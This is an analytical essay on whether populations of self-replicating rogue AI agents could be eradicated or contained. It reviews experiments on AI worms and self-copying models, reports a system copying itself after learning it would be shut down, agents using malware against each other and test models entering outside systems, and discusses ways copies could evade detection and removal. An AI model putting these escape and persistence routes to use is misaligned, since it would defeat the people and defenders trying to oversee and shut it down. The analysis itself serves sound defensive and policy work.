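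The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and household devices. After seven days it had gained full control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies continued to launch new ones.

The worm also used published descriptions to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. This ability could make such a worm much more persistent. While a patched machine stays immune to an ordinary worm, it becomes susceptible to this kind again whenever a new flaw appears, much as people become susceptible again to coronaviruses.

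A worm of this kind can adapt without evolving. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a weight file produces an exact copy, so natural selection has no variation to work on. Hintze also tested models that do vary. In one experiment, a tiny model wrote out a program that trained its successor, and later generations inherited the program's occasional errors. Selection could improve such models, but reproducing by teaching a successor is still too expensive and technically out of reach for a large model. An agent's notes are much easier to change than its weights, as an experiment by Anthropic showed four months after the Toronto study.

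### Small models on household devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports several experiments at Anthropic, two of which are easy to confuse.

In one experiment, researchers divided a Google model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it. They produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. The researchers installed the model themselves, so the experiment showed that it could run on such devices but not that it could spread among them.

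The other experiment did test spreading, but on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. An agent using GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. According to 华尔街见闻, the model it installed had only 8 billion parameters. If so, the installed model probably couldn't have continued the spread, because Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters make mistakes when they attempt the whole process.

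Small models can already do many of the individual steps needed to sustain copies of themselves. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies on what they had learned, their success at this step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, with no change to their weights.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They estimate that a population on household devices would double every few days, which is slow for a worm. A model divided among 15 TV boxes would also stop if any one went offline, unless another box held the same part. If each box is offline 5% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online only 46% of the time. Spare boxes would solve this problem, but each copy would then occupy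 even more devices.

A rogue AI would have plenty of devices to run on. A botnet the size of Kimwolf, which has two million devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the model at 15 devices per copy, according to 华尔街见闻. The devices' combined computing power would equal that of only about 40 high-end data-centre chips.

### Easy targets and large files

Critics have objected to how much help the agents got. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, wrote on X that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines didn't require a login.

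Kurtzer is right that no small model spread among real household devices. The objection about the missing login is weaker, since Zhou and Freeman described their tests as simplified. 华尔街见闻 adds that other benchmarks had already tested whether models can find and break into machines, while getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware had been studied less. But an agent that can do each step separately may still fail when it has to do them all in a row, as the small models did.

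The Palisade study met similar criticism. In Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly argued that the test environments were easy to break into and that even a moderate level of monitoring would change the results. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and real websites rarely expose a machine's login details the way theirs did. They reply that their main contribution was showing what happens after a break-in, and that other work shows models getting better at breaking in.

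The Toronto network was artificial too. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran active defence software. A real network would have well-protected machines among the vulnerable ones, and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* acknowledges that the experiment didn't test whether the worm could find rare targets or evade monitoring. However, the researchers left out features for hiding the worm or resisting removal to avoid building something criminals could use, and a less scrupulous developer could add them.

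*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore considers the Toronto study stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed. It adds that familiar measures, such as dividing up a network, cancelling stolen passwords and patching, would still interrupt the spread.

Large models are also hard to move without being noticed. Experts in The Guardian's *‘No one has done this in the wild’* (2026) pointed out that defenders could detect the traffic. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, so copying it would fill a one-gigabit connection for 16 minutes. Hintze agrees that it would be easy to detect a current large model spreading covertly, although better hardware or algorithms may change that.

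Air and colleagues reply that their agents transferred the files in several different ways, so defenders can't look for one fixed pattern. They also note that companies working on AI routinely move files of this size. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to discover an intrusion.

The reply is fairly convincing for a busy AI data centre, but much less so for an ordinary office, where a sudden transfer of 119 gigabytes would look odd. The ten-day figure covers intrusions in general, including many by people who tried to avoid detection, so defenders might notice an AI worm sooner. But the objection about file size will weaken if small models become capable enough. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 4 gigabytes, about as much as a film.

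### Who would start it?

The agents in the main tests copied themselves because researchers told them to. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. However, Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instructions after learning, during an unrelated task, that people meant to shut it down.

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which it asked three copies of the same Claude model to convert one shared program, each into a different programming language. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, the agents used self-replicating malware against one another. This is some evidence that agents will use self-copying programs to win a conflict, though spreading malware is much easier than installing a working copy of a large model.

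Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about agents acting on their own. That seems right for now, since a criminal can supply both the instruction to spread and the first machines. A population of copies started this way could still persist after the criminals lost interest in it, as Conficker did.

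### Would the copies last?

Whether a population of copies would grow depends on both their success rate and how many suitable targets they find. In the simplest case, the reproduction number is the number of suitable targets a copy finds before somebody removes it, multiplied by its chance of success with each. To replace itself, a copy needs to find about three suitable targets in its lifetime if its success rate is 33%, or about 17 if it is 6%.

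So even the low rates in the later rounds of the Palisade study could sustain a population if copies lasted long enough and targets were easy to find. The study didn't measure how long copies would last or how easily agents could find targets. Air and colleagues gave each agent its target, and they think finding vulnerable servers with powerful enough GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

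In the Toronto results, the worm grew from one copy to about 21 in seven days, an average growth rate of 44% a day, compounded continuously. As a rough estimate, defenders would have to remove copies after about 2.3 days on average to stop growth at that rate. The worm probably spread faster at first, before it began to run out of machines, so defenders would have to remove the early copies sooner. In a real network with few vulnerable machines, the worm would spread more slowly and defenders would have more time.

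Nobody removed copies of the worm during the Toronto experiments, because the researchers treated the network's owner as a passive observer. The researchers say the worm has no single point of failure and that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines. Both claims follow from the worm's design, but a real defender could patch a machine after cleaning it, or disconnect every GPU that the copies rely on.

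The closest thing to a test of survival is in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where an automated process keeps reducing the number of running copies. This puts pressure on the population, but such a process is a much weaker threat than a security team that looks for hidden copies and learns how they spread.

A better experiment would release agents on a network where most machines are well protected and let a security team respond for several weeks. The researchers would record how long each copy lasted and how many new copies it made, as epidemiologists do for cases of a disease. They would also have to check whether agents returned to machines the team had cleaned.

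Inside AI companies, defenders control the machines and can inspect the logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running through a determined effort to shut it down. Models under test also entered real outside systems in 2026, including Hugging Face's. The company's head of machine learning said in ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* that it had contained the attack "very quickly".

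## What would decide whether a rogue AI population could be eradicated?

Hugging Face contained the agents that broke into its servers, but it controlled those servers. A population spread over machines with thousands of owners would be much harder to eradicate. Nobody has yet had to do this, so any forecast has to combine laboratory results with inference from computer worms and human diseases.

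### Where copies could run

The Slammer worm probably died out because the computers it could infect disappeared. A rogue AI could run on any computer with enough memory and processing power for its model, and the number of such computers is growing.

Nolan reports that some of the largest commercial models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up 2.5 terabytes, so it needs at least four servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. Few places have such equipment, and their operators can monitor it and switch it off. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on many home computers.

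Smaller models could turn an outbreak that would die out into one that grows. Suppose a copy tries to spread to 1,000 machines before somebody removes it, one in 1,000 can run its model, and it succeeds on 30% of those. Its reproduction number is 0.3. If developers make an equally capable model small enough to run on ten times as many machines, the reproduction number rises to 3.

That conclusion is an inference, and it assumes that the copy can break into the additional machines just as easily. Many household devices are poorly secured, but there is still little evidence that small models could use them, and the small model that Anthropic ran on TV boxes was extremely slow.

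Copies could also run on rented machines, where no victim would complain as long as somebody paid the bill. AISI's tests found that models were good at renting servers but failed banks' identity checks. Stricter checks on customers who rent powerful chips would therefore help, though an agent could look for a company or country with looser rules. Nobody tracks all the suitable chips already in private hands. Such controls could probably keep a rogue population small, but they are unlikely to eradicate it.

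### Paying for computing power

An idle copy of Conficker used so little of a computer's capacity that the computer's owner had no reason to notice it. A language model needs a lot of computing power whenever it is working, which somebody has to pay for.

If a server with a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour, a copy that runs all the time costs about $1,460 a month. The rental company shuts down a copy that can't pay, perhaps without learning what it was. The cost of computing power therefore raises the removal rate even when no defender is looking for copies.

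Having to pay for computing power also limits growth. If each copy earns $2,000 a month, it has $540 left after rent and can pay the first month's rent for a new copy about every 2.7 months. Defenders could stop a population growing this slowly by finding each copy within 2.7 months on average. The figures are invented, but a population that rents its computing power would probably grow much more slowly than one that steals it.

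It is unclear whether agents can earn that much. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that try to make money from prediction markets, odd jobs and new cryptocurrency tokens. According to its author, many of these attempts fail and some succeed, though real earnings are hard to tell from hype. The author adds that agents can work for much less than people and that some companies offer small servers for free.

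When a copy of a rogue AI runs on a hijacked machine, the owner pays the running costs. Heavy use of the machine may not expose the copy. The Retadup malware mined cryptocurrency, which takes a lot of processing power, and it was still on hundreds of thousands of computers when the French police intervened. However, the owners of expensive AI servers probably watch them more closely than most people watch a home PC.

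However, a copy doesn't have to run constantly. A model file on a disk uses no power, and a tiny program could start it for an hour each week. While the model isn't running, it can't break into other machines or respond to defenders, but it is much harder to notice. The chickenpox virus persists in small communities in a similar way, by lying dormant. So computing costs limit how large and active a population can be, but they don't guarantee that it will die out.

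### Agents that depend on a commercial model

Some agents don't need to copy a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* is about agents built with OpenClaw, free software that became popular in early 2026. OpenClaw can run on an ordinary server because it sends requests over the internet to a language model, usually one that belongs to a large AI company. A handful of text files with an agent's name, character and instructions distinguish it from other agents. These "identity files" total about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of the software.

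In the post's example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a cloud provider. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to create a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its identity files and starts the new agent. This is harmless as long as Alice is in charge and can delete the server. The author worries about agents that keep copying themselves after their owners have stopped paying attention or lost control.

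The larger model in the Palisade study takes up more than two million times as much space as BobClaw's files, so defenders who look for large transfers would miss agents like BobClaw. But every copy depends on the company that runs its model. If the company recognises the agents and refuses their requests, they all stop working at once. Conficker, by contrast, kept spreading after defenders cut it off from its operators.

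The author considers four ways to shut such agents down, and expects each to work only some of the time:

- Hosting companies can delete the servers, unless the agents hide them or use a network that no single company controls. A project called Moltbunker advertised such a network. The author thinks it was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working version could plausibly appear within a year.
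- AI companies can block the agents' requests, but the agents can switch to another company's model or disguise what they are doing.
- Banks can cancel payment cards. Cryptocurrency is harder to stop, because agents may be able to move to new tokens faster than anyone can shut down the old ones.
- Defenders can exploit security flaws in the agents' own software, but its developers are fixing those flaws quickly.

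This is an argument, not a test, and the author's overall estimate runs from simple to very difficult.

Readers of the post disagreed about how serious the problem was. Some pointed out that only expensive commercial models were good enough to run such an agent, and that those models tended to ask for permission before doing anything important. Cryptocurrency payments also leave a public trail. Others worried that agents would move from one company to the next, or fall back on an open-weight model that nobody could switch off. The author told the sceptics that AI companies process tens of trillions of tokens a day, so a careful agent's requests might not stand out. But the author agreed that open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, which left a few companies with a great deal of control.

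One reader expected that to change within six to nine months, or between September and December 2026. In October, Zhou and Freeman reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could complete every step of replication in their simplified tests. They didn't test whether an agent using it could support itself or avoid removal for weeks. Still, dependence on a few companies looks temporary. GLM-5.2 is too large for most home computers, so many agents would still have to pay somebody to run it. But because its weights are public, any company with enough hardware can offer it, and an agent that one company turns away can try another.

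The post recommends testing whether an agent can keep itself running for a week on a service that is hard to shut down. Such a test would help fill the gap in the evidence on how long copies last. The post also recommends that hosting companies prepare ways to spot servers that call AI models unusually often. That would produce many false alarms, since ordinary AI applications also call models often.

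### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep them indefinitely. Even at $50 per terabyte of disk space, the 119-gigabyte model in the Palisade study costs about $6 to store. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm needn't carry its model, because it could download the weights again from a public website. Removing the file from the website would not delete the copies people had already saved. Only two laboratories officially hold the smallpox virus, whereas a popular open-weight model is on an unknown number of disks, nearly all of them for legitimate reasons.

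Stored weights can't restart a population by themselves. A person or a surviving copy has to combine them with agent software and instructions to spread. It is a plausible inference that people would do this deliberately. The operators of Emotet and Qakbot rebuilt their botnets within a year, and the experts who spoke to Live Science expected criminals to use AI agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions Automaton, a project whose creator likes the idea of releasing self-replicating agents.

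A population that depends on restarts levels off at s/(d - b), as an earlier section showed. Here s is the number of restarts per day, d the rate at which copies disappear and b the rate at which each copy makes new ones. Suppose each copy makes 0.05 new copies a day, defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.10 a day, and people start two more each day. Each copy leaves only half a successor on average, so the population would die out if nobody restarted it. With restarts, it settles at

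2/(0.10 - 0.05) = 40 copies

If defenders double the removal rate to 0.20, it settles at

2/(0.20 - 0.05) ≈ 13 copies

Doubling the effort has removed two thirds of the population, but further increases would remove fewer copies, and no removal rate would bring the average population to zero. If defenders removed copies after one day on average, about two would still be running at a typical moment. None would be running about 13% of the time, but somebody would start another within half a day on average.

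If the restarts stopped, the 40 copies would probably be gone in about ten weeks, even at the original removal rate. The 13 copies would probably be gone in less than three weeks.

The formula treats restarts and removal as independent, which is probably too pessimistic. A criminal who releases copies to make money has less reason to do so if they disappear within a day, so faster removal could also reduce restarts. Arrests might help too, but they wouldn't reach hobbyists or governments that wanted such agents.

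Old weights might also become harmless in the way Slammer did. If security improves enough, a model from 2026 may be able to break into very few machines in 2036, so restarting it would achieve little. But whoever restarts the population would presumably use the best open-weight model then available. Governments or developers could keep the reservoir from getting more dangerous by not releasing more capable weights, though they can't recall weights already released.

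### When defenders close an opening

Patching works best against a worm with a fixed set of attack methods, but the AI worm from the Toronto study could devise new ones. Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, describes the concern that AI could take over decisions that human hackers usually make, although not all experts saw cause for panic.

The coronavirus model from the section on diseases suggests how much this could matter. Suppose R0 is 3 and a copy stays on a machine for five days on average. If a cleaned and patched machine then stays safe for three years, about 0.3% of machines are infected at any time. If the copies find new flaws so quickly that a patched machine stays safe for only 30 days, 9.5% are infected, about thirty times as many.

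Defenders can also use AI. If AI monitoring found copies after one day instead of five in the same example, R0 would drop from 3 to 0.6, and the population would die out even if each patch protected a machine only briefly. Sourbut describes much of cyberdefence as finding flaws before attackers do, or at least as soon, and considers the present level of cybercrime costly but largely manageable.

Defenders have some lasting advantages, such as being able to inspect their own machines and having far more computing power than a model spread over TV boxes. But AI monitoring only protects the machines it is installed on, and people who never installed the patch against Conficker are unlikely to buy monitoring for an old router. If manufacturers and internet providers don't build it in, copies of the model could survive on neglected machines long after well-run companies have removed them from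 theirs.

Selection could also make copies harder to find. Exact copies of a model's weights don't vary, so selection can't act on them, but agents can edit their identity files. Versions that spread and survive better would become more common, and an agent might deliberately improve the files before copying them. *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that this could make a population much harder to stop once it has spread, though never more capable than its underlying models allow. Nobody has observed this outside experiments, and many versions would presumably fail. WannaCry offers some indirect evidence, since the versions that lasted were those that owners had least reason to notice. Removing the most conspicuous AI agents could likewise leave the ones that are harder to notice.

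### Could anyone shut it down?

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, thinks we are close to the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". According to Landymore, Ladish thinks this because such an AI could copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world.

Ordinary worms also make many copies of themselves, and the number of copies doesn't determine whether defenders can remove them. Retadup was on hundreds of thousands of computers, but every copy obeyed the same command. An AI copy with its own model would be harder to remove because it needn't follow commands from any server.

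Jamieson O'Reilly, who also criticised the Palisade tests, thinks defenders would almost certainly notice a large model's file transfers before it spread that far. Small models and agents that copy only identity files avoid this problem, but small models can't yet manage the whole process, and a provider can cut off the agents. So every known way for an AI to spread currently has at least one serious weakness.

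Part of the disagreement is about whether "shut down" means removing every copy or containing the spread. Ladish is probably right that nobody could be sure of removing every copy of a capable open-weight agent that had spread to thousands of machines. But defenders don't need to remove every copy to contain it, and the experiments so far don't show that containment would fail.

### Last resorts

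If ordinary defences failed, governments might consider measures that affect the whole world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, assumes that the AI threatens catastrophe and has spread worldwide or soon will. The assessment leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would usually be better if defenders knew where the AI was running.

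The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can create damaging voltages in wires and electronics. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. But a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection.

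The pulses might therefore spare many of the AI's computers while destroying the power grids that people depend on. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be a viable option. They would also do little to the reservoir, since a disconnected disk in a metal cabinet would probably survive.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but not much easier. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

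| Target | What it would take | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, which directs traffic between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | A capable AI might set up other routes |
| The domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run the 13 root servers, nine of them American | Other servers keep copies of the records for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly |
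| Physical connections | Disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | Satellites and private cables would still carry traffic |

Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. It would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies. Even a complete shutdown would, in Vermeer's words, "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. Copies would keep running on the machines they had already reached, and people would have to find them without using the internet to coordinate.

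The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative. A hunter AI could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI was limited to stolen machines. But the restrictions that kept the hunter AI under human control might also make it too weak to win.

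Welchia, the worm that removed Blaster, was a simple version of this kind of self-copying defence, and it overloaded many networks. Vermeer suggests giving digital vermin a kill switch, but warns that the rogue AI might find and use it. Altered versions of the vermin might also ignore the switch, as altered versions of WannaCry did. Defenders who released a self-copying program could have to eradicate it as well as the rogue AI.

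Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning a joint response. The case for planning is strong even if such a catastrophe is very unlikely, because a network operator can't arrange cooperation with a hundred others in the middle of a crisis. The Conficker Working Group needed weeks to recruit the national registries, and it faced a much less capable opponent.

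### How AI compares with smallpox

Smallpox met unusually many of the conditions for eradication. The table shows how well a rogue AI population would meet them, assuming it can run on open-weight models.

| Condition that smallpox met | Does rogue AI meet it? | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|
| No reservoir outside its hosts | No. People can store open weights and restart copies | Evidence that the weights are public; inference that people would keep restarting copies |
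| Infections easy to recognise | Partly. Large models cause heavy traffic and use a lot of power, but small or paused ones could go unnoticed | Evidence on size and computing needs; inference about detection |
| Slow enough spread for defenders to respond | Uncertain. Copies took under an hour each on laboratory servers, but might take days to double on household devices | Laboratory results and an estimate |
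| One cheap measure gives lasting protection | Mostly no. A patch closes one flaw, but copies may find others | Evidence from one laboratory worm |
| Moderate reproduction number | Unknown. It depends on how many suitable machines copies can find | No measurement outside laboratories |
| Governments willing to cooperate until the end | Doubtful. Only 10 countries went ahead with removing PlugX, although 34 had asked for data | Inference from malware |

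The reservoir alone probably rules out eradication in the strict sense, after which everyone could drop their defences. That could change if computers became so secure that no stored model could spread among them, but there is little sign of this yet.

SARS may be a better comparison than smallpox, because hospitals stopped its spread among people even though the reservoir in bats remained. Defenders could similarly reduce the number of running AI copies to zero for long periods if they found new copies quickly and restarts were rare. They would have the best chance while capable models still need powerful hardware or a commercial provider, because a model running on a home computer could go unnoticed, like a COVID-19 patient without symptoms.

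## How much harm would a contained but persistent AI population do?

Defenders who can't remove every copy of a rogue AI may still be able to limit the damage the remaining copies do. Persistence and harm can change separately, as they have for tuberculosis. Between 2015 and 2025, the rate of new cases worldwide fell by 14%, but deaths fell by 35% (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*). The WannaCry versions that outlived the original can't encrypt files, so they do much less damage than it did.

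### Why a small population might be tolerable

Conficker is the most encouraging precedent. By the end of 2009, its operators had lost control of most of the computers it had infected, and the huge attack that many people feared never came. Millions of copies remained, but they did little direct harm to the computers' owners.

That precedent may not apply to AI, because a copy of Conficker could do little without orders except try to spread. An AI agent that runs its own model can choose targets and plan thefts without orders from anyone. Only agents that depend on a commercial model have a comparable weakness, since the company can refuse their requests.

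A better argument for tolerance is that a small population would have little power. A botnet of two million household devices has about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre chips, while a single large AI data centre has more than 100,000. Rogue agents would also have to use some of their computing power to hide and pay their bills. Banks, governments and security companies could run far more copies of models that were at least as good. If the rogue population grew until it was spending millions of dollars a month, the police would have many more ways to find it.

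An attacker doesn't need much computing power if the target is weak. WannaCry, for example, ran on ordinary PCs. Limiting rogue agents to a small share of the world's chips would probably keep them from overpowering a well-defended bank, but it wouldn't protect a hospital that runs old software.

The argument also assumes that the best legitimate AI systems keep improving. If governments agreed to halt the training of more capable models because the risks had become too high, rogue agents wouldn't comply, and some might keep improving themselves. Governments able to enforce such a halt could presumably also cut off most of the chips that rogue agents use, which would make it very hard for the agents to train a competitive model. But hidden agents are harder to find than AI companies, which have offices and employees. A persistent population would therefore make a halt somewhat riskier, even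 if it had done little harm before then.

### Early failures as a warning

Some readers of *Personality Self-Replicators* thought a few rogue agents might do some good. One argued that replicators running amok would improve humanity's chances of survival, because people would see that AI systems can act on their own and against human wishes. This reader suggested that defences should not be good at first, so that the public would be suitably alarmed, but was very unsure about it.

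Another reader replied that deliberately weak defences would spoil the warning, because "the signal has to be real to be meaningful" and people would discount an outbreak that somebody had chosen not to prevent. The first reader accepted the point but doubted that the public was that rational, and added that if defences failed through ordinary incompetence, that would at least be good evidence that people would handle more dangerous AI badly too.

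The reply seems right about deliberately weak defences. People can also lose their sense of urgency before they have finished acting on a warning. After Blaster and other worms spread in 2003, Microsoft released a major update the next year that turned on the Windows firewall by default. This was a real improvement, but Conficker still infected millions of computers four years later.

A third reader expected the first replicators to be barely competent and to get most of their money from cryptocurrency scams. They would take the easiest money and waste most of it on computing, leaving less for a more capable replicator that came later. They would also give defenders practical experience before that replicator appeared. The post's author agreed that early replicators might have some benefits, but thought the direct harm was clearer and that there were less harmful ways to remove the easy money.

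The author has the better case, because new users with poorly protected accounts keep supplying easy money, much as births supply measles with new hosts. Clumsy agents would leave less for a later, more capable agent only while they kept stealing, and that agent could rob them. Protecting the accounts would stop both kinds of agent from stealing from users.

The same reader also argued, by analogy with antibiotic resistance, that the worst response would be to make replication harder until the number of agents fell, then stop before it reached zero, because the survivors would be the agents best able to withstand that measure. The author agreed, provided the agents were evolving. If there were only a few kinds and they changed little, the danger would be smaller.

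Taken literally, the advice would rule out most containment, since defenders can rarely be sure of removing every copy. It makes more sense as advice about which measures to choose. The next generation will be harder to remove if copies survive because they disguise their traffic better, but not if they survive only because their machines happened to be switched off.

### Replicators that trade

The reader who expected clumsy scammers also pointed out that fraud and theft are a small part of the economy compared with trade that benefits both sides. If self-replicating agents make money in roughly the same proportions, people would probably be glad to do business with most of them.

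This may be true of self-copying agents in general, but it is less convincing for rogue ones. An agent that does useful work can usually find a person or company willing to be responsible for it, and then it is no longer rogue. The agents left without an owner would include a disproportionate number that nobody wanted to take responsibility for. Customers also couldn't sue a rogue agent that took their money and disappeared.

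Honest rogue agents would have to compete with companies selling the same services, often with the same models. In the previous section's example, a copy earned $2,000 a month and paid $1,460 in rent. If competition pushed prices down by 27%, the copy would have nothing left after rent, and it would have to steal, find free computing power or shut down. An agent on a hijacked machine pays no rent, so low prices would hurt honest agents more than dishonest ones.

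### Endemic diseases can be deadly

Societies also live with endemic diseases, which still kill many people. Tuberculosis killed about 1.13 million people in 2025, according to Shetty's account of the latest World Health Organization (WHO) report. Malaria killed about 610,000 in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025).

The number of infections is a poor predictor of the number of deaths. Malaria caused about 282 million cases in 2024 and killed roughly one person for every 460 cases. Tuberculosis caused far fewer cases but killed about one person for every nine who fell ill that year. As with COVID-19, we could not tell how dangerous an AI population is just from knowing that it is endemic.

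The comparison with disease has limits, since malware rarely kills people and there is no evidence that a small rogue AI population would cause deaths on anything like the scale of endemic disease. But it does show that a threat can still do serious harm after societies have learned to live with it.

Endemic diseases harm some groups more than others. About 95% of malaria deaths are in WHO's African region, and most of those who die are children under five. Thirty countries have 88% of tuberculosis cases. The harm from rogue AI agents would probably be uneven too, falling mostly on people and organisations that can't afford good security. A government or a large technology company might consider the situation tolerable because its own losses were small.

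Even an inactive copy can be a sign of further trouble, because the weakness that let it in may also let in other attackers. Machines with leftover Conficker infections were unusually likely to be part of the GameOver Zeus botnet as well. Criminals could also take over the rogue agents and any passwords those agents had stolen.

### The cost of permanent defence

Smallpox cost about $300 million to eradicate, after which countries could stop vaccinating against it. Tuberculosis programmes received $6.6 billion in 2025, 30% of the annual target for 2027. Malaria programmes received $3.9 billion in 2024, less than half of their 2025 target. Health services will have to keep spending as long as these diseases exist.

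Avoiding a permanent cost can justify a lot of spending at the start. At 3% interest, a defence that costs $1 billion a year forever is as expensive as a single payment of about $33 billion today. If governments could spend much less than that to prevent a rogue population from establishing itself, prevention would be cheaper than permanent defence, even if the population never caused a disaster.

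Companies need most of these defences anyway, because patches, backups and network monitoring also protect against human criminals. The extra cost of a small rogue population might therefore be modest, as long as the agents behave like other cybercriminals. It would be much higher if every company that rents out computers had to check its customers' identities and watch for hidden agents.

Defences that must last forever also have more chances to lapse. Namibia had 122,612 confirmed malaria cases and 122 deaths in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that diagnosis and treatment remained strong but mosquito control had fallen behind. The previous spraying campaign had reached about 40% of its target households, while WHO recommends 85%.

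Missed spraying may not be the only cause. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) reports that cases have risen across the region for two years and lists climate change and funding cuts among the threats to malaria control. Good treatment probably helped keep deaths in Namibia to about one per 1,000 confirmed cases, even though prevention had failed.

The effects of a lapse can also take time to appear. MedicalBrief, a South African medical news site, reports a WHO official's warning that lasting cuts in foreign aid could cause up to two million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2025 and 2035. Yet in 2025 WHO saw no clear damage to tuberculosis care in the badly affected countries where funding had fallen, so a finance ministry could easily conclude that the cuts were safe.

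A small AI population could surge in the same way. In the previous section's example, two restarts a day and a removal rate of 0.10 a day kept the population at 40 copies. After years of seeing only 40 copies, defenders might well lose interest and try to save money. If the removal rate then dropped to 0.03 a day, the copies would multiply faster than defenders removed them, because each copy would still make 0.05 new ones a day. After a year there would be about 207,000 copies, if enough suitable machines existed.

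### Constant numbers, better models

An old worm can do only what it was programmed to do. Any copies of Slammer still running in 2016 were no more capable than those from 2003. An AI agent, however, could replace its model whenever somebody published a better one, so each copy could become more dangerous even if the number of copies stayed the same for years.

Suppose defenders hold a population at exactly 1,000 copies, and each copy initially manages one theft a month. Suppose also that new models double the copies' ability to steal every year, while better security repeatedly halves their success. The number of thefts per month after t years is

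1,000 × 2^(t/a - t/d)

where a is the number of years in which the copies' ability doubles, here one, and d is the number of years in which defences double in strength. All these rates are hypothetical.

| Defences double in strength | Thefts per month after 1 year | Thefts per month after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Every two years | about 1,400 | about 5,700 |
| Every year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
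| Every eight months | about 700 | about 180 |

The number of copies is the same in every row, so a count of infected machines would not distinguish a problem that is disappearing from one that has grown 32-fold. Reducing the number of copies helps, but if the agents improve faster than the defences, it only delays the harm. In the second row, the harm doubles every two years, so halving the population delays it by two years, and removing 90% of the population delays it by less than seven.

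Averages can also mislead, because some machines never get better defences. Suppose half of the initial thefts are from well-kept machines whose defences double in strength every eight months, and half are from neglected machines whose defences never improve. After five years there would be about 16,100 thefts a month, nearly all from the neglected machines. In reality the agents would eventually run short of things worth stealing, but the losses could be severe before then.

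Malaria is a slower example of the same race. Mosquitoes in 48 countries now resist the main insecticide used on bed nets, and at least eight African countries have confirmed or suspected resistance to malaria drugs. WHO estimates that vaccines, nets with two ingredients and other newer tools helped prevent about a million deaths in 2024, but the death rate that year was still more than three times the target.

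An AI population might not improve as steadily as the example assumes. Better models may need more memory, so fewer machines could run them. An agent might also decline to replace its model, since the new one could have different goals or refuse to continue its work. But agents that did upgrade would probably survive and spread better, so over time they would make up more of the population. For agents built on commercial models, upgrading may only require changing a setting.

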